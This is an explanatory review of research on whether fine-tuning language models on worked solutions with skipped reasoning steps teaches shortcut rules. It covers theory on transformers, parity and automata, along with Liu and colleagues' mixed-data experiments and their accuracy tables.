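# Does fine-tuning on skipped reasoning steps teach language models shortcuts?

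## Skipped steps, shortcuts and harder problems

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on examples of the answers its developers want. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the examples are usually worked solutions, each with a question, intermediate steps and a final answer. The intermediate steps are usually called a chain of thought, and a model fine-tuned on such solutions writes one when given a new question. Many of these solutions skip steps, and researchers disagree about how this affects the model.

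Some of the gaps are accidental, because human experts omit steps they find trivial. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), ordinary mathematical training sets are missing many steps as a result. Other gaps are deliberate, because long chains of thought cost money to generate. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning on shortened solutions as a common way to reduce that cost.

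### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. SFT adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the given solution become more probable. For a question q and a solution with tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, training minimises

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

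which is small when the model gives each token of the solution a high probability, given the question and the tokens already written.

That sum doesn't depend on whether each line follows from the one above it. If a solution jumps from its first line to its fourth, training makes the model better at writing the fourth line straight after the first. The model might learn to do the missing computation internally, or it might learn a simpler pattern that produces the same line on the training problems.

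Models also learn the style of the solutions they are trained on. DeepSeek-R1 often breaks off its reasoning to try another approach, and *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that the smaller model Qwen3-8B did the same after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. So a model trained on solutions with gaps will probably write solutions with gaps.

### What counts as a step

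Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, give the equation A × B × x × C − D/F = 0, to be solved for x. In four steps:

1. A × B × x × C = D/F
2. A × B × x = D/F/C
3. B × x = D/F/C/A
4. x = D/F/C/A/B

In two steps:

1. A × B × x × C = D/F
2. x = D/F/C/A/B

Both are correct. The first is a complete solution, meaning one that shows every step the task defines. The second is a skipped solution, meaning one whose final answer is correct but which merges or omits at least one step. Whether a solution counts as skipped depends on how the task defines a step. Many schoolteachers would accept the two-step version as full working, and it counts as skipped here only because the task definition requires a separate line for each division.

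In artificial tasks that decision is easy to make precise. Matsutani and colleagues generate problems that are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 so that the numbers stay small. They call the number of operations in one written step the compression granularity, g, so that

number of operations = g × number of steps.

A complete solution has g = 1. At g = 2, a problem with eight operations takes four written steps. Real solutions rarely divide the operations evenly between steps. The two-step solution above has one operation on its first line and three on its second.

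Ordinary mathematical prose has no agreed list of operations to count. *Mind the Gap* instead splits solutions at line breaks and treats the move between two neighbouring steps as complete if it is sound and detailed enough. Otherwise, the move is a "thought leap". How much detail is enough depends on the reader, and a larger model may be able to follow a move that a small model can't.

### Three ways to lose a step

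Suppose someone buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen at $5, and pays with a $20 note. The full solution for the change has three steps: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, and 20 − 17 = 3.

One way to shorten a chain of thought (CoT) is to merge two operations into one step, as in 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, followed by 20 − 17 = 3. This omits the intermediate value 12 but still shows every operation, so a reader can redo the work. Matsutani and colleagues call this form Composed CoT.

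Another way to skip a step is to delete a line. Without its middle line, the solution reads 3 × 4 = 12, then 20 − 17 = 3. The operation that produced 17 is missing, along with the line that showed its result. Implicit CoT, from Matsutani and colleagues, deletes lines in a regular pattern, keeping only the last operation of each group. Random deletion removes steps by chance, whether or not the remaining steps still follow.

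The third kind of omission drops steps that cancel out. Liu and colleagues use a task in which someone starts out facing a given direction, such as north, and follows a list of turns. For "right, left, around", the complete solution goes east, north, south. The skipped solution goes directly to south, because a right turn followed by a left turn changes nothing. This loses no information about the final direction, provided the model learns that opposite turns cancel. A model that instead learned to ignore any pair of turns would get "right, right" wrong, because two right turns reverse the direction.

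Researchers can build a training set from complete solutions, solutions with skipped steps, or a mixture of both. They can write the solutions with skipped steps by hand, generate them with a script, or have the model being trained write them. In self-generated skipping, the model attempts the training problems in fewer steps, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the correct final answer, without checking the steps.

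### Valid abbreviations and shortcuts

Whether a skipped step does harm depends on the rule the model learns from it. For example, adding 4,786 and 3,548 digit by digit takes four steps: 6 + 8 = 14, write 4 and carry 1; 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, write 3 and carry 1; 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Adding two digits at a time takes two steps: 86 + 48 = 134, write 34 and carry 1; 47 + 35 + 1 = 83. Either way the sum is 8,334. Adding in pairs of digits with the right carry works for numbers of any length, so it is a valid abbreviation, meaning a shorter derivation that is correct for every input.

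Suppose a model trained only on numbers of up to three digits has learned to add the last three columns, write down any carry that remains, and stop. This rule is right for all one million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, but for 4,786 + 3,548 it gives 1,334 instead of 8,334. The rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training distribution without the computation the task requires, and fails elsewhere. A model has a shortcut bias if training has made it tend to use such a rule where it needs the full computation.

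Even a valid abbreviation is harder to learn than the steps it replaces. Ignoring carries, adding one digit at a time involves 100 possible pairs, while adding two digits at a time involves 10,000. A model could write two-digit steps in the right form but have learned only some of those sums, so correct-looking abbreviations do not show that it has learned the general rule.

### Why familiar problems cannot settle it

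Test problems are in-distribution if they are like the training problems, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from them in a stated way, such as length. No in-distribution test, however large, could show that a model had learned the three-column rule above instead of real addition, because both give the same answers on those problems.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tests this by planting a signal in the training problems that always agrees with the answer, so a model can fit the training data perfectly by following it. In one version the signal is a value deep in the written working that the model can copy. In another it is whether the answer falls at an even or an odd position in the text. The test problems keep the same format but break the link between signal and answer. Models trained on chains of thought usually still gave the answer that the signal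 predicted. The experiment shows that models will take a shortcut when one is available, but it does not show how often natural training data offers one. The signal was in the written working itself, so writing the steps out did not prevent the shortcut.

More data does not necessarily help. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (2025), models trained on questions and answers with no written steps kept improving on familiar problems as the training set grew to as many as ten million examples, but their OOD accuracy levelled off. Training on complete solutions can leave a similar gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on complete solutions to sums of up to three digits, and it scored 100% on such sums but 0.06% when one of the two numbers was longer. The perfect score did not predict this failure, but the failure alone doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. It may have learned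 the procedure but failed to keep track of the digits in a longer sum.

### Four kinds of OOD test

"Out-of-distribution" covers several quite different tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

The most common test uses problems longer than any in training. Liu and colleagues train on numbers of up to three digits and test on numbers of four to seven digits. Matsutani and colleagues train on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and test on those with 32 to 104.

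A test can also use a length between two training lengths. Suppose a model is trained on problems with 8, 16 and 24 operations, and every training solution has g = 2, so the model has only seen operations written two at a time. A nine-operation problem is shorter than some of the training problems, but it leaves one operation over. Testing on in-between lengths is useful because it separates the difficulty of a long problem from the difficulty of an unfamiliar step size. Matsutani and colleagues reserve the term OOD for problems longer than the training ones, though they use lengths of 9, 11, 13 and 15 in a later stage of training.

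Other problems are harder because of their structure, whatever their length. In Matsutani and colleagues' arithmetic chains, each result feeds into exactly one next operation. A problem that requires combining two separately computed results has a different structure, even if it has fewer operations. The equation A × x + B = C × x is also short, but x appears on both sides, so someone who has only learned to move one symbol at a time away from a single x will get stuck. Liu and colleagues say that their tests increase length and compositional complexity (how many parts a problem combines) but don't cover more advanced kinds of difficulty.

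Finally, *Mind the Gap* fine-tunes models on mathematics and tests them on logical reasoning. A gain there is harder to attribute to familiarity with the format of the training problems, but also harder to trace to any particular step that the training solutions included or omitted.

### How people learn to skip steps

The idea that skipping steps might be a sign of skill comes from psychology. In "How People Learn to Skip Steps" (1996), Stephen Blessing and John Anderson studied people learning an artificial version of algebra called Symbol Fun, on which Liu and colleagues based one of their tasks for language models. Participants saw a string of unfamiliar symbols, some for operators and some for quantities, and had to transform it line by line until a particular symbol stood alone on the left of a divider. In ordinary notation, a typical problem goes from −x + A = B to −x = B − A to x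 = B + A.

The last line is wrong in ordinary algebra, which would give x = A − B, but it is right in Symbol Fun, whose rules only partly follow those of algebra. *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples* (Blessing, 1996) explains that an artificial task let the experimenters control what people knew at the start. The language-model version keeps the rules of ordinary algebra and disguises only the symbols.

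Blessing and Anderson distinguished two kinds of skipping, based on what participants said while thinking aloud. In overt skipping, a person stops writing a step but still does it mentally. In covert skipping, which may come with more practice, the person no longer does the step even mentally, but the written work looks the same as in overt skipping.

Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, tested whether students who stop writing a step also stop doing it in their heads. They gave 26 undergraduates 96 Symbol Fun problems each, and made half of them skip the intermediate line from the start and the other half only after problem 48. At four points the students also judged whether one line followed from another, sometimes with a line missing in between. Among those who had begun by writing every line, a performance gap on the pairs with a missing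 line grew over the session. Blessing and Dronek took this as a sign that these students kept doing the step in their heads after they stopped writing it. The experiment was small, and the inference from response times is indirect.

Practice can also replace a computation with a memory. *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* (Delaney, Reder and colleagues, 1998) notes that new strategies in mental arithmetic often replace intermediate steps with a single act of recall. How people are taught also seems to matter. On a chemistry problem described in *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems*, 43% and 57% of students in two teaching formats skipped the first two solution steps, and none in a third format did.

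Language models skip steps because of their training data or instructions, not because of time pressure or mental fatigue. The steps they write can still differ from the steps they compute. A model may carry out a step without writing it. It may also write an intermediate step but compute the answer directly from the question (skip-step reasoning), even though the text suggests that it used the step (stepwise reasoning).

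### The two views

*Mind the Gap* argues that missing steps damage learning in general. A more specific worry is that they teach models rules that work on the training problems but fail on harder ones. Liu and colleagues argue that mixing complete solutions with solutions that have skipped steps avoids this and can even improve accuracy on harder problems.

The two sides partly agree. Liu and colleagues suspect that training only on skipped-step solutions may lead a model to rely on shortcuts, so they defend mixing them with complete ones. More recently, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) also argues for omitting steps, but reports that trimming the middle of a solution helps models that are already competent enough to infer what is missing, and does little or nothing for weak ones.

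## The case that missing steps teach shortcuts

The argument that missing steps teach shortcuts goes as follows.

1. To reproduce a skipped solution, a model has to carry out several operations in one prediction. This follows from what it means to merge or delete a step.
2. Several operations at once are harder to learn than one at a time. Theorists have proved this for one kind of problem, in a simplified model.
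3. Over a limited range of training problems, several rules give the same answers. This is a point of logic, and the three-column addition rule is an example of it.
4. Training tends to find the easiest of these rules, which may not be the correct one. Experimenters have measured this in some small models and found the opposite in others.
5. The easier rule breaks on longer or differently built problems. Experimenters have measured this too, mostly in models that write no steps at all.

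Applying the argument to fine-tuning also requires assuming that a pretrained model (one already trained on a large amount of text) learns from solutions with a few gaps in much the same way as a small new model learns from answers alone. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

### What a network can do without stepping

Current language models are transformers, networks that predict each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A longer problem gives each layer more to process at once but doesn't add layers. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the network has layers, the network can't do one step per layer. It has to write out intermediate results and read them back, or use a method with fewer consecutive steps.

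Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out when such methods exist. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the step-skipping experiments.) They studied finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. If q is the state and σ the input, the machine follows

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where δ gives the next state. The turning task is an example, with the four compass directions as states and the turns as inputs. Updating the direction after every turn takes as many consecutive steps as there are turns.

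A quicker method combines neighbouring turns before working out any direction. "Right, right" makes a half-turn whichever way the person was facing. Combining turns in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes three rounds for eight turns and ten rounds for 1,024. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

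An even quicker method for the turning task is to add up all the quarter-turns and keep the remainder after division by four. The number of layers this needs doesn't depend on the number of turns. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that such methods exist for a large class of automata, called solvable automata. Outside that class, a fixed number of layers is not enough for long inputs, unless two classes of circuits that theorists believe to be different are actually the same.

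Liu, Ash and colleagues call all of these methods shortcuts because they need far fewer layers than the calculation has steps. But they are correct for every input, so in the terms used here they are valid abbreviations. The danger is that a network learns one only partly.

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, shows how this can happen. One method goes through the string and flips the answer at every 1. Another counts the 1s and then looks up whether that count is odd, which a transformer can do in a single layer. But the network has to learn separately for each count whether it is odd. In a string of 100 random bits, the chance of 80 or more 1s is less than one in a billion, so a network trained on such strings has almost certainly never learned whether 80 is odd or even. The flipping method doesn't have this problem because it never uses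 the count.

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs on each automaton scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. On parity, though, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from half, and it fell sharply on longer strings. Transformers that wrote down every state kept perfect accuracy in both tests. Those transformers also had a built-in bias toward recent tokens, so the written states may not fully explain their accuracy.

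The pattern of errors fits a network that counts, but Liu, Ash and colleagues don't claim to have shown that their trained networks use exactly the methods in the proofs.

### Why several steps at once are hard to learn

A network with enough layers for a calculation may still fail to learn it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analyse this for a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model has to find out which. They write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the answer is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose these are x₂, x₄, x₆ and x₈. A complete solution has three steps:

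1. x₁₇ = x₂ × x₄
2. x₁₈ = x₆ × x₈
3. x₂₁ = x₁₇ × x₁₈

Each line depends on two earlier values. Without the first two lines, x₂₁ depends on four input bits, and knowing any three of them gives no information about it. In Li and colleagues' terms, the order of the interaction, r, is the number of values that matter jointly.

Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. If the network looks back over m earlier tokens, the part of the gradient that points to the relevant ones shrinks in proportion to m⁻ʳ. Random variation among n training examples adds noise, which shrinks roughly as 1/(m√n). For the signal to stand out from the noise, n has to be at least of the order of

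m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ log m.

With m = 20, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is 400 examples for r = 2 and 64 million for r = 4. Skipping two short lines means the model needs far more examples to learn the last line.

The proof covers a network with a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use) and a second component designed for parity. Experiments support the same conclusion. On 16-bit parity, Li and colleagues replaced written steps with latent tokens, extra positions that hold internal values instead of words. Training then took up to 314,000 updates to reach 100% accuracy, but at most 33,400 when they added a training objective that tied the latent tokens to the missing steps. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles of three to ten steps. It scored 100% with written steps, 78% with plain latent tokens and 95% with latent tokens tied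 to the steps.

None of this shows that a model learns a shortcut. The parity models learned slowly, but they reached perfect accuracy. Parity also has no easier pattern to learn, because no smaller set of bits predicts the answer. A model can learn a shortcut only if something simple in its training data correlates with the answer. Li and colleagues find some such correlations in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and suspect that models trained on too little data fit them. Simple patterns produce a stronger gradient, so a model would probably learn them first. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

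Some steps can be skipped with little harm. Someone who reads that the Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France and France is in Europe could skip the middle of the chain, because "Louvre" predicts "Europe" without it. Li and colleagues argue that this is often true of commonsense questions but usually not of mathematics.

Solution length matters much less when the learner sees every step. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of complete solutions a learner needs doesn't grow with their length, provided the rule for a single step is simple enough.

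He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested chains with regular gaps. They trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of elements of A₅, a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects in which the order of multiplication matters. They trained some to write the running product after every element, and others to write it only after every k-th element. The models that wrote every product reached 100% accuracy, while all those that skipped products stayed at chance (1 in 60).

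Too few layers can't fully explain the failure. Four-layer networks that wrote no steps, but were trained to predict the running product at every position, could track about 30 elements in one pass. A network of that size should therefore be able to compute across a short gap, and training probably failed to find the rule. This is strong evidence that gaps can hurt, but the networks trained with gaps failed outright, which any test on familiar problems would reveal. Shortcuts are more worrying because a model that learned one would pass that test.

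There is also theoretical evidence on the other side. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with several layers can learn from a manageable number of examples to compute parity without writing any steps, if training starts with complete solutions and removes the written steps in stages. In their experiment, a four-layer network learned the product of 16 relevant bits out of 30 and reached 100% accuracy with no written steps.

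Huang and colleagues helped that network considerably by using the structure of the complete solution to fix in advance which positions each layer would update. They also tested it on inputs of the same length as those in training. The proof still rules out the strongest version of the argument, that missing steps always prevent a model from learning the correct rule. The outcome also depends on what the model learned before the steps were removed.

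### Adding and subtracting without written steps

The most detailed evidence that models choose an easier rule comes from simple arithmetic. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch on problems like this one:

m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22. What is b?

The model had to answer without writing any steps. All results were remainders after division by 23. Training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 different patterns of numbers and operations for each length above one. Lin and colleagues made sure no test problem repeated a chain of calculation from the training set, so the model couldn't recall intermediate results.

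When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

To see how, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on two slightly different problems, copied some internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. The model seemed to compute each intermediate result at the end of its equation and use it in the next one. When they blocked attention to anything before the current equation, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the model could attend to the previous result.

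A model that had never seen a written step learned to work step by step, and the procedure carried over to longer problems. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that missing steps must teach shortcuts. But the result depends on the fixed order of the equations. Each variable always came from the equation just before, so the model never had to find where a variable was defined.

Lin and colleagues then trained a new model on problems with the equations shuffled. Its accuracy fell from 100% on two-step problems to 87% with three steps, 57% with four and 43% with five, even when the test problems were in the original order. Most of the errors were on problems that involve subtracting a variable.

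In the example, m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. If the model ignores the variables and chains the numbers together with the signs in front of them, it gets 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 21. If the middle equation were z = m − 11, the same rule would give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it, and the rule doesn't account for this. When no equation subtracts a variable, the rule is always right, whatever order the equations are in.

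The table shows the accuracy of models trained on shuffled equations when they solve five-step problems with the equations in order. The columns give the number of equations that subtract a variable.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 79% | 62% | 40% |
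| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, with 500,000 five-step patterns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 47% |

The model trained from scratch did no better than guessing, which would score about 4%, once two equations subtracted a variable. Activation patching on the pretrained GPT-2 Medium supports the explanation. In three-step problems, the internal values at a variable's position affected the answer only when the problem subtracted that variable.

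I think "shortcut" needs some care here, because the model trained from scratch did more than chain numbers. It solved all the two-step problems, about a quarter of which subtract a variable. It also failed on problems like those it was trained on, since a quarter of the later steps in its training data subtract a variable. A shortcut in the strict sense would have worked on all problems of the kinds seen in training and failed only on others. Lin and colleagues measured a preference for an easy rule that covers part of the training data.

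He and colleagues found a similar preference on another multiplication task, one that a network with a fixed number of layers could in principle solve exactly. Without a written chain, their models learned only the easy part of the task, which is the part of the product that doesn't depend on order. They got one in four of the longest problems right, the score a model would get by working out that part and guessing the rest.

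The table also shows that the problem shrinks with pretraining and more data, which matters for fine-tuning because fine-tuned models have had plenty of both. But the problem doesn't disappear. The pretrained GPT-2 Medium does better when the equations are in order, and when they were reversed, its accuracy was already down to 6% when three of them subtracted a variable.

### Errors that grow with length

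A rule that seems right over a few steps can go badly wrong when applied many times. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this for linear regression, where the task is to estimate coefficients from example data. The training solutions use gradient descent, starting with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. Each solution shows a limited number of adjustments, K. At test time, the model applies the adjustment it has learned more than K times.

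These solutions stop early but have no gaps, so the analysis is about how much step-by-step training a model needs. It applies only indirectly to skipped steps.

Two quantities decide the outcome. One is α, the number of data points in each problem divided by the number of coefficients. The other is the training budget,

φ = τ(K − 1),

where τ is the number of training problems divided by the number of coefficients. Longer solutions and more problems both raise the budget.

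When α is below 1, each problem has too little data to determine the correct adjustment. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without repeated numbers. Turning [2, 1, 3] into [1, 2, 3] fits both "sort" and "remove duplicates, then sort".

In this situation, more training steps can at first make long calculations worse. With a very small budget, the model adds nearly the same amount at every step, whatever its current estimate. Along the affected directions, the estimate z follows

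zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + ηc,

where η is the step size and c comes from the data. The squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With a somewhat larger budget, the model starts to use its current estimate, but in the wrong way:

zₜ₊₁ = rzₜ + ηc, with r larger than 1 in absolute value.

Each step now multiplies the existing error by r. If r is 1.1, fifty steps multiply the error by about 117. With more training, the error no longer grows without limit. Once φ exceeds 1/α, which is 1.6 for α = 0.625, the model reproduces gradient descent exactly, even at lengths beyond those it saw in training.

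Takanami and Pehlevan derived these results for a very simple network with one adjustable matrix. They then trained two less restricted attention models and saw the same rise and fall in long-run error. The result supports the worry that a rule learned from limited examples can fail on long problems, but it also means that adding steps to a training set won't always help right away.

### From small models to fine-tuning

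Most of these experiments differ from fine-tuning on solutions with skipped steps in two ways. The models in the arithmetic and automata experiments wrote nothing before the answer, whereas a solution with skipped steps usually still shows most of the work. A gap of two operations may be small enough for a model to learn the correct rule. Most of the models were also trained from scratch, while a pretrained model may already be able to do the missing steps.

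Larger pretrained models take shortcuts when they answer without written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on multi-step reasoning, including questions that require combining two facts. It reports work by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the start of the question had no direct association with the answer. But in an experiment by Guo and colleagues, also described in the survey, fine-tuning moved models from guessing to looking up the intermediate fact, so fine-tuning can evidently either encourage or discourage shortcuts.

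No experiment described so far has shown that a pretrained model fine-tuned on ordinary solutions with a few gaps learns a rule that works on the training problems but fails on harder ones. The case also barely covers training sets that keep some complete solutions, which is the kind of mixture Liu and colleagues defend. A model trained on such a set can learn the missing steps from the complete solutions instead of learning a rule that skips them.

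## The case that mixing skipped and complete solutions is safe

Liu and colleagues were the first to directly test a mixture of skipped and complete solutions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) on short problems and tested them on longer ones. Both models are now outdated, and Microsoft retired them from its Foundry model catalogue in mid-2025.

Their method keeps a complete solution to every problem in the training set and has the model write the shorter solutions itself. The model writes them after learning the complete ones, so most of the jumps in the shorter solutions should be ones it can already make.

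### How the training works

Liu and colleagues start with D₀, a set of problems with complete solutions. They add the instruction "Solve it in n steps" to each problem, where n is the number of steps in its solution. Fine-tuning on this set produces a first model, M₀, which should have learned to write solutions with the requested number of steps. Training then continues in rounds, numbered by k.

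1. The researchers give the latest model, Mₖ₋₁, the training problems again, but ask for n − 1 or n − 2 steps. If that would leave no steps at all, they ask for n.
2. They keep a solution only if it has fewer than n steps and the right final answer. The solutions they keep form the set D′ₖ₋₁.
3. They add these to the complete solutions: Dₖ = D₀ ∪ D′ₖ₋₁.
4. They train a new model, Mₖ, on Dₖ, still with step instructions, and use it in the next round.

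The equation A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 has a complete solution in four steps. The researchers would also ask the model to solve it in three steps and in two. If the two-step solution ended in the right answer, they would include it in the next training set alongside the four-step one.

The main experiments run for five rounds. The complete solutions stay in the training set throughout, while each round's skipped solutions replace the previous round's. This differs from the staged training that Huang and colleagues analysed, in which the written steps gradually disappear.

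Liu and colleagues test separate models from those that write the skipped solutions. After each round, they train a fresh model on Dₖ without step instructions, because in practice nobody knows in advance how many steps a new problem needs. Dₖ often contains both a long and a short solution to the same question, and nothing in the question indicates which one the model should write.

The filter can't remove shortcuts, because they give right answers on the training problems. Any protection against them has to come from the complete solutions.

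Complete solutions show the model the correct steps, but they don't force it to use those steps when it writes a shorter solution. Training makes both the long and the short solution more probable. The model could learn the long one as a step-by-step calculation and the short one as a separate rule that happens to fit the training problems. The mixture is safe only if the model reuses what it learned from the complete solutions when it skips steps. Liu and colleagues' main evidence for this reuse is the model's accuracy on harder problems.

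### Where the first skips come from

A model that has only seen complete solutions may not be able to shorten them. Liu and colleagues try to get shorter solutions from such a model, M₀, which they train only on the complete solutions in D₀. They call this a cold start.

The process worked for Llama 2 on algebra, though only just. When the researchers asked for one step fewer, the model always wrote the requested number of steps, but only 8.14% of its answers were right. With two steps fewer, 2.77% were right. This gave about 430 and 115 correct skipped solutions. The first mixed training set combined these with 5,770 complete solutions, a ratio of roughly one to ten. That was enough to start the process, and by the end more than 90% of the model's skipped solutions were correct.

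On the other two tasks, addition and directions, Llama 2 almost never followed an instruction to use fewer steps after a cold start. Liu and colleagues therefore used a warm start, which adds some hand-made skipped solutions to the first training set. For addition, they merged two randomly chosen one-digit steps into one two-digit step. For directions, they left out pairs of turns that cancel, such as "right, left" or "around, around". Each solution had only one skip. The first examples of skipping in these tasks were therefore valid abbreviations.

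After the warm start, Llama 2 got 98.35% of additions right with one step fewer and 82.58% with two steps fewer. On directions, it got 85.47% and 29.62%. Guessing among the four possible directions would score about 25%, so some of the direction solutions with two steps fewer probably passed the filter by luck. Faulty working is much less likely to end in the right answer in addition.

The share of skipped solutions grew over the rounds. For Llama 2, the number of training updates implies that they made up about half of the final training set for directions, and between half and two-thirds for algebra and addition. The headline results therefore come from a mixture with a large share of skipped solutions.

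### The three tasks

Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which a script can generate every step.

The first is the symbol algebra based on Blessing and Anderson's experiments. In ordinary notation, a solution to A − B = C × x swaps the sides to get C × x = A − B, then divides by C to get x = A/C − B/C. The researchers used algebra software to check that every intermediate line was equivalent to the final answer.

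The other two tasks are column-by-column addition and the turning task, in which each line of a complete solution gives the current direction and the remaining turns. For example, someone who faces north and has to turn right, around and left first faces east with "around, left" to go, then west with "left" to go, and finally south.

Each task has two sets of OOD problems, one further from the training problems than the other.

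| Task | Training problems | OOD-easy | OOD-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | up to 7 variables and 5 steps | 8 or 9 variables | 10 to 14 variables, at least 9 steps |
| Addition | both numbers up to 3 digits | one number up to 3 digits, the other 4 to 7 | both numbers 4 to 7 digits |
| Directions | up to 10 turns | 11 to 20 turns | 21 to 30 turns |

The training sets are small, with 5,770 algebra problems, 2,885 additions and 2,080 lists of turns. The harder addition and directions problems are just longer. The harder algebra problems also contain variables that never appeared in training, so a model that could handle the extra steps might still fail because of an unfamiliar symbol.

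### Accuracy after five rounds

The table compares models trained only on complete solutions with models trained on the fifth-round mixture. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the average number of steps the model wrote. All figures are averages over three training runs, whose results sometimes differed widely.

| Task and model | Training data | In-distribution | OOD-easy | OOD-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
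| Algebra, Llama 2 | complete only | 99.87% (3.19) | 85.91% (4.79) | 7.94% (11.57) |
| | mixed | 99.80% (2.43) | 90.67% (4.05) | 8.10% (10.92) |
| Addition, Llama 2 | complete only | 100.0% (2.86) | 0.06% (3.25) | 0.00% (3.69) |
| | mixed | 99.17% (1.46) | 13.97% (1.49) | 4.75% (2.06) |
| Directions, Llama 2 | complete only | 100.0% (7.01) | 90.00% (15.77) | 42.00% (19.39) |
| | mixed | 100.0% (6.45) | 89.33% (14.87) | 51.80% (19.49) |
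| Algebra, phi-3-mini | complete only | 99.60% (3.19) | 98.04% (6.16) | 4.05% (10.01) |
| | mixed | 99.90% (2.75) | 98.95% (5.60) | 11.13% (7.98) |
| Addition, phi-3-mini | complete only | 99.92% (2.86) | 35.93% (5.03) | 5.39% (5.44) |
| | mixed | 99.93% (2.08) | 46.61% (2.31) | 14.98% (2.59) |
| Directions, phi-3-mini | complete only | 99.83% (7.01) | 91.47% (15.46) | 62.67% (24.85) |
| | mixed | 99.70% (6.12) | 93.73% (14.44) | 73.87% (23.77) |

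On familiar problems, training on the mixture reduced the number of steps with almost no loss of accuracy. The largest drop was 0.83 percentage points, for Llama 2 on addition, where the average number of steps fell by half.

On harder problems, average accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and fell by 0.67 points in the other, Llama 2 on OOD-easy directions. All six OOD-hard scores rose, by 0.16 to 11.20 points. If the skipped solutions had taught these models to rely on shortcuts that the complete-only models lacked, accuracy should have fallen on these tests, but it mostly rose.

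But most of the OOD-hard scores are still poor. The mixed-data models solved at most 15% of the hardest additions and 11% of the hardest algebra problems, so they did not learn a procedure they could apply reliably regardless of length.

### Why skipping might help

When Llama 2 was trained only on complete solutions instead of the mixture, it often stopped too early on addition problems. A column-by-column solution needs at least four steps if either number has four or more digits, but the model averaged only 3.25 steps on the OOD-easy problems and 3.69 on the OOD-hard ones.

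Liu and colleagues give one such failure, for 3,909 + 641. The complete-style solution drops the last digit of 3,909 and correctly adds 390 and 641. It adds 0 + 1, then 9 + 4, then 3 + 6 with the carry, and gets 1,031. The model has in effect turned the problem into a three-digit addition, the longest kind in its training data.

The skipped solution to the same problem starts with 9 + 1 = 10, then adds the next two columns together as 90 + 64 + 1 = 155, and finishes with 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The result, 4,550, is correct. Merging two columns let the model handle a four-digit number in three steps. Longer problems may be easier for a model that takes bigger steps, because its solutions stay close to the lengths it saw in training.

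The models did take bigger steps. Over the rounds, Llama 2 more often added several digits in one step, and it got more of these steps right. By the fifth round, it wrote about two steps to add two numbers of four to seven digits each.

Fewer steps also leave fewer places to make a mistake. In one algebra example from Liu and colleagues, the complete-style solution divides an equation by C but leaves the term B undivided, and the error stays in every later line. The skipped solution avoids the mistake and merges the last two steps. If each written step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step solution would be right about 60% of the time. Merging two pairs of steps would raise that to 66% if the merged steps were also right 95% of the time, but would lower it if they were right less than about 90% of the time.

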